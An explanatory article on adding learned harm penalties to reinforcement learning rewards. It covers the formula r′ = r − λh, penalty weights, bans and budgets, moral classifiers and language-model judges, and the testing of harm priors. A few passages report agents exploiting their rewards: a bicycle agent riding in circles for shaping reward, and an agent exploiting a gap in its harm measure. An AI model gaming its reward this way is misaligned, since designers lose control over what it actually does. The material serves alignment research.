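# Learned harm priors as penalty terms in reinforcement learning agents

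## What a learned harm penalty is and why agents are given one

A learned harm penalty is a deduction from a reinforcement learning agent's reward, or from the agent's estimate of how good an action is. The size of the deduction depends on how harmful a separate model rates the action. Before the agent starts its task, researchers train this model, the harm prior, on human moral judgements or on stories labelled for good and bad conduct. Designers add the penalty because rewards written to measure progress on a task often leave out harm to other people.

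### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, such as its location in a game and the objects there, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, or a probability to each available action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of all future rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives in twenty steps adds about 0.36 to the return.

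Many algorithms estimate Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values only has to pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimates after each action by moving Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. An actor-critic agent instead trains an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates the return to come. The critic's estimates show which of the actor's choices turned out better than expected.

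### Rewards that leave out harm

In reinforcement learning, only the reward marks one outcome as better than another. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, give the example of a post office robot that earns a reward for every form it stamps. The robot may have chances to help customers, but it earns no reward for doing so.

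Some reward functions go further and reward harm. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) examined 25 commercial text adventures, games in which the player types commands and scores points for solving puzzles. They marked every place in the source code where a player can do something morally significant, then followed walkthroughs in which human experts reach the maximum score. Of the actions that earned reward, 17.2% were immoral. That label covers any act that is bad in some respect, even one that other considerations might justify. But the experts took few unnecessary immoral actions, so the figure reflects the scoring more than careless play. One game awards points for killing a lizard in a gruesome way, and another doesn't penalize the player for blowing pepper into a butler's face.

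Longer training does not fix this omission. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proves that if neither an agent's reward nor its inputs depend on which outcomes count as harm, changing the harm labels has no effect on training. He checked this in a small simulated world where an agent can bring water to thirsty people or do its own task. When he reversed every harm label, the agent's policy developed exactly as before. The condition is strict, because many rewards partly reflect other people's welfare. Balogh's agent can also earn a token of thanks for serving water, which gives it a reason to help only until the reward for its own task outweighs the thanks.

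### The formula

A harm penalty puts the missing quantity into the reward. In its basic form:

r′ = r − λh(s, a)

Here r is the task reward, the number the environment gives for progress. The harm score h(s, a) is the harm prior's rating of action a in state s, often a probability between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more harm. The penalty weight λ is a positive number that sets how many points of task reward the agent loses per unit of harm. The agent learns from the result, r′. Some versions score the action's outcome instead of the action. Others leave the reward unchanged and subtract the penalty from the Q-value when the agent chooses an action.

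Suppose a game awards 10 points for getting into a safe by threatening the watchman and 4 points for getting in by asking him for the key. The harm prior scores the threat at 0.9 and the request at 0.1. With a penalty weight of λ = 5, the threat is worth 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 and the request 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the agent still does better by threatening him. With λ = 10, the values are 1 and 3, so the agent does better by asking. The rewards and harm scores are the same in both cases, and asking becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 7.5.

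The same calculation appears outside work on moral judgement. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an action's utility as its outcome minus β times a harm rate, which compares the action with a reference action. Here β plays the same role as λ, and the paper interprets it as the degree of risk aversion.

### Why the harm prior comes first

Having a person watch the agent and supply h by hand is impractical because training takes so many steps. Hendrycks and colleagues ran each of their methods 125 times, with up to 15,000 training steps per run, so a person judging every step could have faced nearly 1.9 million judgements for a single method. Annotating the games took a team of students six months. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore kept the annotations for evaluation and used another source of moral knowledge to guide the agent.

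Writing the rules in advance is no easier, since an open world allows endlessly many bad outcomes. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) describes problems with learning from human demonstrations. Demonstrations take time to provide and often fail to carry over to new situations. It is also hard to demonstrate *not* doing something. And an agent that learns while it acts may keep doing harm until it has finished learning.

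Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an agent should not have to discover by trial and error that murder is bad. A model that has already learned this from text can score murder as harmful before the agent ever commits it. How much this helps depends on where the score is applied. If it lowers the action's value when the agent is choosing what to do, it can prevent the first attempt. If it lowers the reward, the agent receives the penalty only after acting, so it must try the act at least once or learn to avoid it from similar cases.

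Training the harm prior separately also lets a designer write the task reward without thinking about norms. Al Nahian and colleagues point out that one classifier, trained beforehand on labelled text, can then serve different tasks. Another reason for the separation is that the task reward can corrupt the judgement of harm. In one of Balogh's experiments, the agent started with a rule that was too cautious in one place and incomplete in another. When the agent's measure of acceptable conduct could also learn from its own reward, the agent corrected the needless caution but exploited the gap in four runs out of five. A frozen measure kept both faults. A measure that learned only from what happened to the people affected corrected both, though this requires reliable information about those people. Like the frozen measure, a harm prior that stays fixed during the task can't be changed by the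 task reward, but it keeps any mistakes it starts with.

### Penalty, ban and limit

A large enough reward can outweigh a harm penalty. In the example of the safe, λ = 10 deters the agent only while the threat earns less than 12 points. Balogh gives the general condition. If a harmless option is worth R and the penalty for harm is c, the agent prefers the harmful option when its reward exceeds R + c. With R = 3 and penalties of 1, 10 and 1,000, the agent switched to the harmful option at rewards above 4, 13 and 1,003 respectively.

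A finite penalty c can prevent the agent from preferring a harmful action in every case only if action values are bounded. If every action's value lies between −M and M, then in the worst case the harmful action is worth M and the best harmless one is worth −M, so c must exceed 2M. Because M bounds values rather than single rewards, c may need to be much larger than any single reward. At γ = 0.95, rewards between −1 and 1 can add up to values as large as 20 in either direction, so a penalty on those values would have to exceed 40.

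A ban forbids any action with a harm score above a threshold τ, which the designer sets. At τ = 0.5, the agent never threatens the watchman, even for a million points. Mathematically, a ban is an infinite penalty, but a large finite penalty can have the same effect where rewards are small. Hendrycks and colleagues subtracted 10 from the Q-values of actions above their threshold, which they describe as effectively a ban. Because an action with a score of 0.49 gets no penalty and one with 0.51 is forbidden, small errors in the harm prior near the threshold matter a great deal. A ban also needs a rule for situations in which every action is above the threshold. In that case, Balogh's agent takes the action with the best acceptability score.

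With a limit, the designer sets a harm budget, which is the total measured harm allowed per episode (one run of the task from start to finish) on average, and the agent seeks the highest task reward within that budget. Suppose the agent opens the safe once per episode and the budget is 0.5. The policy with the highest task reward then threatens the watchman (harm 0.9) in half of the episodes and asks him (harm 0.1) in the other half, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A limit gives the designer direct control over how much harm the agent does on average, but not over which harms make up that amount.

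### Why the penalty has to change the best policy

Reward shaping means changing the reward from which an agent learns. Designers usually add rewards to speed up learning by guiding the agent towards a distant goal, and most of the theory aims to keep the best policy the same. A harm penalty, by contrast, is meant to change the best policy. Added rewards can also change it unintentionally. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a well-known case from 1998 in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal, and learned to ride in circles to collect that reward repeatedly.

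Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward of every transition from s to s′ the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole sequence of states, the terms cancel because each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added. The discounted total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. (In tasks that end, the potential of the final state should be zero.) Every policy from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change and riding in circles earns nothing extra.

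A harm penalty in this form would be useless because it would not change which policy is best. Let the state just after the threat to the watchman have a potential of −9 and all other states a potential of 0, with γ = 0.95. The agent loses 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 on entering that state. It receives 9 on leaving, which is worth 8.55 after one step of discounting. The two amounts cancel, so the threat remains the best policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a Q-learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values have the potential added. Harm scores used this way would make the agent reluctant at first, but experience of the task reward could wear that reluctance away.

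The term λh does not cancel, so it can make a different policy the best one. Ng and colleagues also proved that any addition to the reward outside their form (apart from rescaling the reward) may do this unless the designer can assume more about the environment. This is a risk for a designer who only wants faster learning. In a game that rewards threats, however, the designer wants the best policy to change, because the one with the highest task reward is the one they want to get rid of. But the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, so whether the new best policy is the one the designer intended depends on the harm prior and the weight.

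### Origins

Researchers developed the method between 2016 and 2021. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first released in 2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues subtracted a learned danger score from the Q-learning target, but their danger model learned from the agent's own catastrophes during the task. In 2019 Frazier and colleagues trained a classifier beforehand, on a children's comic strip about good and bad behaviour, and proposed it as a prior for agents. In 2021 Al Nahian and colleagues used that classifier as a prior in text games, and Hendrycks and colleagues did the same with a language model trained on everyday moral judgements. Researchers have since applied the idea to training language models. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) builds on a 2025 framework by Tennant and colleagues, in which a language model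 plays the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal, and learns from its payoff plus a weighted moral score for each action. The 2026 paper replaces that score with a second language model's rating of the player's moral reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its researchers did not check those ratings against human moral judgements.

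## Choosing the harm prior and testing it before training

To use the formula r′ = r − λh, a designer must choose the model that produces the harm score h and the text that model reads. The designer can test both choices before training any agent, which takes far fewer resources than running agents and counting the harm they do.

### From a children's comic to 1.7 million judgements

Frazier and colleagues trained their classifier on the comic strip *Goofus & Gallant*, from the American magazine *Highlights*. Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well, so each panel is already labelled. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published from 1995 to 2017, replaced the boys' names with pronouns and trained several models on half of the sentences. The best model was BERT, a language model already trained on general text. It classified 90.8% of the other half correctly,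 compared with 61.4% without training on the comic. Twenty people who did the same task agreed with the comic's labels 81.8% of the time, so the classifier had probably learned the strip's conventions as well as its morals.

In *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) retrained BERT on 832 of the sentences and reached 94.05% accuracy on the rest. A ready-made sentiment model, which sorts text into positive and negative, got 62.46%, so BERT had learned more than tone. Mixed conduct remained difficult, such as a boy telling his father that he broke the camera and apologising. Scores on such a small collection also look fragile. When the researchers used only the 819 panels with suitable pictures, the best text model's accuracy fell to 72.9%, although its training set was only about a fifth smaller. Adding the pictures raised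 accuracy to 76.8%.

For an agent, accuracy outside the comic matters more. In their 2021 paper on text games, Al Nahian and colleagues cite 83% and 85% on two other text collections without further training. Frazier and colleagues' original results are lower. Without further training, their best models scored 74.1% on plot points from *Plotto*, a 1920s writers' handbook, and 73.1% on summaries of science fiction stories. Accuracy rose to 83.8% and 87.4% only after the models trained on labelled examples from each collection. A designer with no labels for a new task should expect accuracy closer to the 73–74% scored without further training.

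*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much larger source, ETHICS, with over 130,000 examples in five parts. The commonsense part contains about 21,000 first-person scenarios, and a model must predict whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. Crowd workers wrote the short scenarios in pairs, one clearly wrong and one not. Other workers relabelled them, and the researchers dropped those with low agreement. The long scenarios come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. A model trained on this material therefore learns mostly from clear-cut cases.

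RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT pretrained on about ten times as much text, scored 90.4% on the ordinary commonsense test after training on ETHICS. It scored 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, on a harder test that the researchers filtered to remove examples with superficial clues. This filtering tends to keep examples that models get wrong, so 63.4% probably understates the model's accuracy on ordinary text. But the drop suggests that the model relied for part of its 90.4% on clues that may be missing from a game.

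The utilitarian part of ETHICS asks which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it. A model gives each scenario s a number U(s), and training reduces the loss

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂))

where s₁ is the more pleasant scenario and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as U(s₁) rises above U(s₂). RoBERTa-large put 79.5% of the ordinary test pairs in the right order and 62.9% of the hard ones. As a harm prior it has an obvious weakness, because a successful theft may be quite pleasant for the thief.

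*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) combined the commonsense part of ETHICS with four other collections into a bank of 1.7 million judgements and used it to train Delphi, a model with 11 billion parameters. Delphi gave the right judgement on 92.8% of new items from the bank, against 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the time. A few added words can change its verdict. For example, it rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) later published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

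In their 2025 paper on the comic, Al Nahian and colleagues object that Delphi's material comes from Reddit and similar forums and may carry those forums' biases. A comic written to teach manners avoids that problem, but it has fewer than 1,400 sentences, all from one American magazine.

| Harm prior | Training data | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* classifier | About 700 sentences in the 2019 version | One sentence | Two unbounded scores, for acceptable and unacceptable conduct |
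| RoBERTa-large, commonsense | 13,910 scenarios | A first-person scenario, from one sentence to several paragraphs | Probability that the act is wrong |
| RoBERTa-large, utilitarian | 13,738 ranked pairs | A scenario | Unbounded pleasantness score; low values count as harm |
| Delphi | Most of 1.7 million judgements | A described situation | Probabilities of good, neutral and bad, or a short verdict |

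Some of these outputs need converting before they can serve as h. If the comic classifier gives scores of a for acceptable conduct and b for unacceptable conduct, the usual conversion is h = eᵇ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). With a = 1 and b = 3, h is 0.88. The pleasantness score has no natural zero, so a designer must choose a cut-off below which an action counts as harmful.

### Language-model judges

Recent systems often use a language-model judge for the same purpose. The judge is a general-purpose model that is given the case and a definition of harm in its prompt and returns a rating. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate software through its screens, describes judges as a source of reward for tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules. A judge needs no moral training set, and a designer can change the definition of harm by rewriting the prompt. The main alternative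 is a trained cost model, such as the one in Safe RLHF, a method for training language models under a limit on harm.

Judges vary a good deal in accuracy. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2023) reports that GPT-4 did much better than earlier models, and better still when the prompt explained the context of the judgement and included similar labelled examples. *JETHICS* (2025) reports that, on a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS, GPT-4o scored over 90% on both the commonsense and utilitarian parts, and four smaller open models scored between 80% and 89% on the commonsense part.

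Small models can score much lower without preparation. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1-8B initially scored 65% on commonsense questions and Mistral-7B scored 67%. A procedure that uses no human labels raised these scores to 86% and 96%, respectively. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports 71% for a model given no examples. The test items and languages differ too much to rank these results, and the strongest models of 2026 probably score higher. Still, an unprepared small model can be a worse harm prior than RoBERTa-large was in 2020 after training on fewer than 14,000 scenarios.

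A judge's scores can also be compared directly with human ratings. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), language-model judges supplied both the training reward and the measure of harm. The paper's three authors rated 150 responses on a five-point scale without knowing the evaluation judge's scores. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.786 between the judge and the average human rating and 0.807 among the human raters. The corresponding rank correlations were 0.831 and 0.822. The judge ranked responses about as well as a person did, but it rated some groups of responses as less harmful than the human raters had. The researchers trust it more to track changes in harm than to measure absolute levels. Absolute levels matter for a harm penalty with a fixed threshold, because a judge that rates everything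 slightly too low will pass acts that people would flag.

### Action, context or outcome

In the Jiminy Cricket text adventures, the harm prior of Hendrycks and colleagues takes only the agent's command as input, with "I" added in front and a full stop at the end. "Open safe" becomes "I open safe." The score can't depend on who owns the safe or where the agent types the command, so a program can store the score and reuse it, which saves computation. Because phrasing can affect such scores, Al Nahian and colleagues had crowd workers describe the actions in their games instead of relying on their own wording.

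A prior can also take the scene as input. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) gave Delphi the action together with the game's last two descriptions. An attack on a bear can then get a lower harm score when the bear is about to maul a child. But two descriptions won't include earlier events, such as the owner of the safe giving permission ten turns ago. Context changes people's verdicts too. Crowd workers who read the 15 preceding turns agreed with the games' own good-or-bad labels only 67% of the time.

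Some harms are not apparent from the command or the scene. For example, pushing a button may flood the building even though the command "push button" sounds innocent and the room looks ordinary. Hendrycks and colleagues say the fundamental advantage of penalising the reward is access to consequences. But the penalty comes only after the first flood, unless the designer adds a model that predicts outcomes.

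The delay matters less when researchers only want to evaluate an agent. In *The Shadow Self* (2026), a judge receives the full scenario after the run, including the motive and the type of risky action to look for, and gives yes-or-no verdicts on the agent's conduct. Even a complete record may not settle a borderline case. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* describes a system called ProRe in which the judging model sends an agent back into the live environment to gather evidence, which adds work to each verdict.

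The computation a harm prior needs depends on the number of ratings as well as the size of the model. A prior that influences the agent's choices must rate every candidate action, while one that only penalises outcomes rates just what happened. If an agent considers 30 candidates at each of 15,000 steps, rating them all takes 450,000 ratings, compared with 15,000 for the outcomes. At one second per rating, made one after another, that is 125 hours compared with a little over four. Hendrycks and colleagues took 3.95 hours for one run of 15,000 steps in the game *Zork I*, so rating only the outcomes at that speed would have roughly doubled the time. RoBERTa-large is small enough to run alongside the agent, though they first had to cut the agent's peak memory from 9.06 to 2.52 gigabytes.

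Ammanabrolu and colleagues considered it infeasible to have Delphi rate actions at every step. They instead used Delphi once, in advance, to rate a set of recorded game actions. They then used this set to train a model of 117 million parameters, about a hundredth of Delphi's size, to propose actions. They weighted each example in proportion to 1 − P(bad), where P(bad) is the probability Delphi gave that the action was bad in its context. An action with P(bad) = 0.9 therefore had a ninth of the influence of one with P(bad) = 0.1.

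This tradeoff has changed little since. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training language models that use tools, uses its judge model mainly for evaluation, because calling an outside model for every attempt adds a long delay for a small gain in signal. It offers a compact text classifier for use inside the training loop instead. The judge model mostly checks whether answers are based on retrieved sources, but a harm judge would add the same delay.

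### Testing the harm prior on game actions

Accuracy on moral stories is weak evidence of accuracy on text-adventure commands, so Hendrycks and colleagues also tested their priors on the games. They followed the expert walkthroughs and, at every step, had the agent's action generator propose 100 commands. The game annotations showed which of these were immoral. They then scored the commands with each harm prior and drew a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

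An ROC curve shows how well scores separate two groups at every possible threshold τ. Its vertical axis is the true positive rate, the share of harmful actions that score above τ. Its horizontal axis is the false positive rate, the share of harmless actions that do. Take five actions from the example of the watchman:

| Action | Harmful? | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten the watchman | Yes | 0.90 |
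| Force the rusty gate | No | 0.40 |
| Take the watchman's key | Yes | 0.30 |
| Ask for the key | No | 0.10 |
| Wait | No | 0.05 |

At τ = 0.5 the prior flags only the threat, which is half of the harmful actions and none of the harmless ones. At τ = 0.35 it also flags the gate, so the false positive rate rises to one third while the true positive rate stays at one half. At τ = 0.2 it flags the theft as well, and the true positive rate reaches 1. Joining such points gives the curve.

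The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has six such pairs, and the scores order all but one correctly (the theft scores below the gate), so the area is 5/6, or 83%. Random scores give 50% on average, and perfect scores give 100%. For Jiminy Cricket, the commonsense model reached 72.5%, which means it put more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. The utilitarian model reached 59.4%, only a little better than chance, perhaps partly because it focuses on what is pleasant for the person acting.

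The area under the curve summarizes performance across all thresholds, but an agent needs a single threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues set each model's threshold to give a false positive rate of 10%. The commonsense model then flags scores above 0.39, and the utilitarian model flags scores below −1.92. Because both priors flag harmless actions equally often on this test, a later comparison of agents is fairer. Hendrycks and colleagues used the same thresholds in their experiments with penalties on the reward and on the choice of action.

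The test's practical strength is that its commands come from the same generator that supplies the agent's choices. But its situations come from an expert's route, and a learning agent soon gets stuck or wanders off that route. The thresholds also depend on labels from the same games later used to evaluate the agents. A designer without labels could come close to these thresholds by flagging the highest-scoring tenth of all actions, as long as harmful actions are rare.

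A judge that answers only yes or no gives a single pair of error rates instead of a curve. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this on a related task, detecting moral themes in Reddit comments. For comments about care, the theme closest to harm, GPT-4o-mini had a false positive rate of 8.9% and missed half of the true cases. Claude Sonnet 4 had a false positive rate of 24.4% and missed 25.6%. A BERT classifier trained for the task had lower rates than Sonnet 4 for both errors, 21.7% and 15.6%, but a version tested outside its training domain lost most of that lead. BERT gives graded scores, so a designer can trade one error against the other by moving the threshold. To do the same with a yes-or-no judge, the designer has to change the prompt or the model, or ask for a graded rating.

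The spread of the scores is also worth checking, because subtracting the same penalty from every candidate does not affect which one the agent chooses. If every candidate scores 0.6, each loses 0.6λ and the agent's preference does not change. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a similar result for a training method that compares several attempts at the same problem, where a judge that gives every attempt the same score adds nothing to their ranking.

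### Why most flags can be wrong

A false positive rate of 10% may be too high if harmful actions are rare, because most flags can then be wrong. Suppose that 3 of 100 candidate actions are harmful, and assume that the prior detects 40% of them. On average, it flags 1.2 harmful actions (3 × 0.4) and 9.7 harmless ones (10% of 97), so only about one in nine of its 10.9 flags is correct.

Better detection alone would not solve this, because a prior that caught all three harmful actions at the same false positive rate would raise 12.7 flags, and fewer than a quarter would be correct. To make half of the flags correct while still detecting 40% of the harm, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.2%. If 30 of the 100 candidates were harmful instead of three, the original prior would raise 12 correct flags and 7 wrong ones.

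Accuracy alone doesn't reveal the problem. In the original example, the prior classifies 88.5 of 100 actions correctly, while a useless prior that never flags anything would classify 97 correctly.

Even so, a prior whose flags are mostly wrong can reduce harm. After it removes the flagged actions, 89.1 candidates remain on average, of which 1.8 are harmful. An agent choosing at random would pick a harmful action about 2% of the time instead of 3%. A trained agent, however, may choose a harmful action every time if the task reward favours one that the prior missed. It may also get permanently stuck if the only way forward is among the 9.7 harmless actions flagged by mistake.

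## Adding the penalty to the reward and setting its size

After testing the harm prior, the designer must choose the penalty weight λ. If λ is too small, the agent still gets more total reward by causing the harm than by avoiding it. If λ is too large, the penalties incurred while finishing the task may exceed the reward for finishing it. A weight that avoids both problems doesn't always exist, but in a small environment the designer can check with simple arithmetic.

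### How a penalty reaches earlier decisions

Suppose an agent can open a safe in two actions, picking up a crowbar and then breaking the lock. Picking up the crowbar earns nothing and has a harm score of 0. Breaking the lock earns 1 and has a harm score of 0.8. With λ = 0.5, the penalty for breaking the lock is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the agent receives 0.6, and a Q-learning agent lowers its estimate of that action's value from 1 to 0.6. The next time it picks up the crowbar, it moves that action's value towards γ times the best value available afterwards. With γ = 0.9, that target is 0.54, down from 0.9. The penalty thus lowers the value of picking up the crowbar, although the prior scored that action as harmless. On a longer path, the penalty takes more updates to affect the first action and its effect shrinks by a factor of γ at each step, so a penalty of 0.4 k steps ahead lowers the present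 value by 0.4γᵏ.

The update uses the value of the best next action, so the penalty fully lowers the values of earlier actions only when the agent has no good alternative to the harmful one. Suppose the agent could also hand the crowbar to a caretaker and then ask him to open the safe, for the same reward of 1. Handing it over is worth 0.9, more than the 0.6 for breaking the lock, so picking up the crowbar keeps a value of 0.81. The agent therefore learns to avoid breaking the lock but not to avoid picking up the crowbar.

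In an actor-critic agent, the critic lowers its estimate of the state that follows picking up the crowbar, so the actor picks it up less often. The critic estimates the return from the actor's current behavior, not the best possible behavior, so it will rate the crowbar as worth picking up only once the actor has started to use the caretaker.

### The weight at which the agent changes paths

For any policy, let T be the expected discounted task reward and H the expected discounted harm score. Under the penalised reward the policy is worth T − λH, which is a straight line when plotted against λ. If a harmful policy has totals T₁ and H₁ and a harmless one has T₀ and H₀, with H₁ greater than H₀, the agent prefers the harmless policy when

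λ > (T₁ − T₀) / (H₁ − H₀)

The numerator is the task reward that the agent gives up by behaving well, and the denominator is the harm it avoids.

Suppose a task pays 1 on the last action and γ = 0.9. A two-action harmful path is worth 0.9 at the start, because its reward arrives one step after the first action. A four-action harmless path is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. If the first action on the harmful path scores 0.8 for harm and every other action scores 0, a penalty with weight λ reduces the harmful path's value to 0.9 − 0.8λ. The two paths are equal at λ = (0.9 − 0.729)/0.8, or about 0.21, and any larger weight makes the agent take the harmless path.

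This break-even weight depends heavily on the task:

- If the task pays 10 instead of 1, the break-even weight rises tenfold, to about 2.1.
- With γ = 0.99, the detour costs the agent very little and a weight of 0.025 is enough.
- If the harmful action comes second instead of first, the agent discounts the penalty once, and the break-even weight rises to 0.24.
- Without a harmless path, the agent has to choose between harm and stopping, and stops only when λ exceeds 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13.

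A weight that works in one environment is therefore a poor guide to the weight for another, even with the same harm prior.

### When harmless actions have harm scores too

Real priors rarely give harmless actions a score of 0. Al Nahian and colleagues used their comic-strip classifier to rate how unacceptable the actions in their text games were, and averaged the ratings over several descriptions of each action. The average was 0.365 for "go south", 0.289 for "shoot robbers" and 0.235 for "wait". If a designer subtracted these ratings from the reward, the agent would lose more reward for going south than for shooting robbers, and would still lose 0.235 for waiting.

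Much smaller errors than these can leave the designer with no good penalty weight. In the example of the two paths, every harmless action might score 0.3, while doing nothing scores 0 and the harmful first action still scores 0.8.

| Option | Discounted task reward | Discounted harm score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful path | 0.9 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.07 | 0.9 − 1.07λ |
| Harmless path | 0.729 | 0.3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 1.03 | 0.729 − 1.03λ |
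| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty now lowers the value of the harmless path almost as much as that of the harmful one, because the harmless path has twice as many actions and each one is penalized. Its value drops below zero at λ = 0.71, while the harmful path stays above zero until λ = 0.84. The agent therefore takes the harmful path at any λ up to 0.84 and does nothing above that. The two paths become equal in value at a λ of about 4.5, but both are then worth far less than doing nothing.

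No value of λ makes this agent complete the task harmlessly, even though the prior scores the harmful action highest and so has an area under the ROC curve of 100%. That area depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the total penalty also depends on their size and on how many the agent accumulates.

A threshold solves the problem in this case. If the designer counts every score above 0.5 as 1 and every other score as 0, the harmful path is worth 0.9 − λ and the harmless path is still worth 0.729. Any weight above 0.171, however large, then leads the agent to complete the task harmlessly. But this fails if the prior wrongly flags the first action on the harmless path. Both paths then lose λ, and the harmful one stays better until the weight is so large that the agent gives up. A threshold also can't help when a harmless action gets a higher harm score than a harmful one, as "go south"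 does compared with "shoot robbers" in the averages above.

### Calculating the weight in advance

In a small enough environment, a designer can compute the break-even weight before training. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto et al., 2022) gives a general method. The designer keeps the task reward and the moral reward separate, finds every policy that is best for at least one weight, and compares the two with the highest moral value. The break-even weight is the one at which these two policies have the same weighted total reward. Above it, the more moral policy is best.

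Their example is a game in which an agent walking to a destination finds rubbish in its way. The agent earns 20 for arriving and loses 1 for every step before that. The moral reward is −1 for throwing the rubbish at another agent and +1 for putting it in a bin. Three policies are best for some weight:

| Policy | Task value | Moral value | Best when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the rubbish without regard for others | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
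| Regimented: never throws it at anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: takes it to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last crossing comes from (1.43 − 0.59)/(0.24 − 0.12) = 7. A Q-learning agent trained with a weight of 7.1 learned to use the bin, and its values settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes. At a weight of 6, in the middle row, the agent has stopped hurting people but still falls short of what the moral reward describes. A designer who sets the weight by trial and error and checks only for violations would not notice the shortfall.

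The method comes with a proof that a sufficient weight exists if the environment is finite and ethical behaviour is possible in it. The noisy example, in which no weight led to harmless completion, is consistent with this proof because the theorem guarantees a weight for the policy with the best moral score, and with noisy scores that policy is doing nothing. In the rubbish game, the designer writes the moral reward by hand and can make sure it is highest for the intended behaviour, but with a learned prior the designer has to check that it is.

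*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) uses linear programming to extend the guarantee to several moral values at once. In its example, an autonomous vehicle balances safety, comfort and its own progress, and its behaviour changes with the order in which these are prioritised.

### Three small worlds

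To calculate a weight, a designer needs the values of the competing policies, which are rarely available in larger environments. Al Nahian and colleagues instead trained agents in three small text games and compared ways of combining the task reward with the classifier's scores. Task reward and good conduct conflict differently in each game.

- In Playground World, the agent is a member of a sports team. It puts on its gear, joins the team meeting and goes out to play. It can also help its teammates or interrupt them, but the task requires neither.
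- In Superhero World, the agent gathers information about a bank robbery and stops it. It can beat the informant and shoot the robber, or do the informant a favour and persuade the robber to surrender. The violent route is shorter.
- In Clerk World, the agent finds and stamps forms in a post office. Each time it stops to help a customer or a coworker, it loses the chance to earn a reward for one of the forms.

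A baseline agent learned from the task reward r alone. The other three used the classifier's scores, a (acceptable) and b (unacceptable):

- GG-pos multiplies the reward by the first score: r′ = r × a.
- GG-mix multiplies it by the difference: r′ = r × (a − b).
- GG-shaped learns from the ordinary reward but changes the actor's choices. The actor gives each action a raw preference ℓ, which a standard function (the softmax) converts into a probability. GG-shaped replaces ℓ with ℓ × (a − b) before that conversion.

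All four are actor-critic agents. The researchers trained each one five times per world, for between 1,000 and 4,000 episodes.

| World | Baseline | GG-pos and GG-mix | GG-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Full task score, few optional good deeds | Full task score; about 40% of GG-pos's actions counted as normative | Full task score; about 40% of actions counted as normative |
| Superhero | Full task score, mostly by the violent route | Full task score, almost always by the peaceful route | Full task score, more often by the peaceful route but not consistently |
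| Clerk | Highest task score, no help for others | Almost no help for others | About 40% of the highest observed task score, much more help for others |

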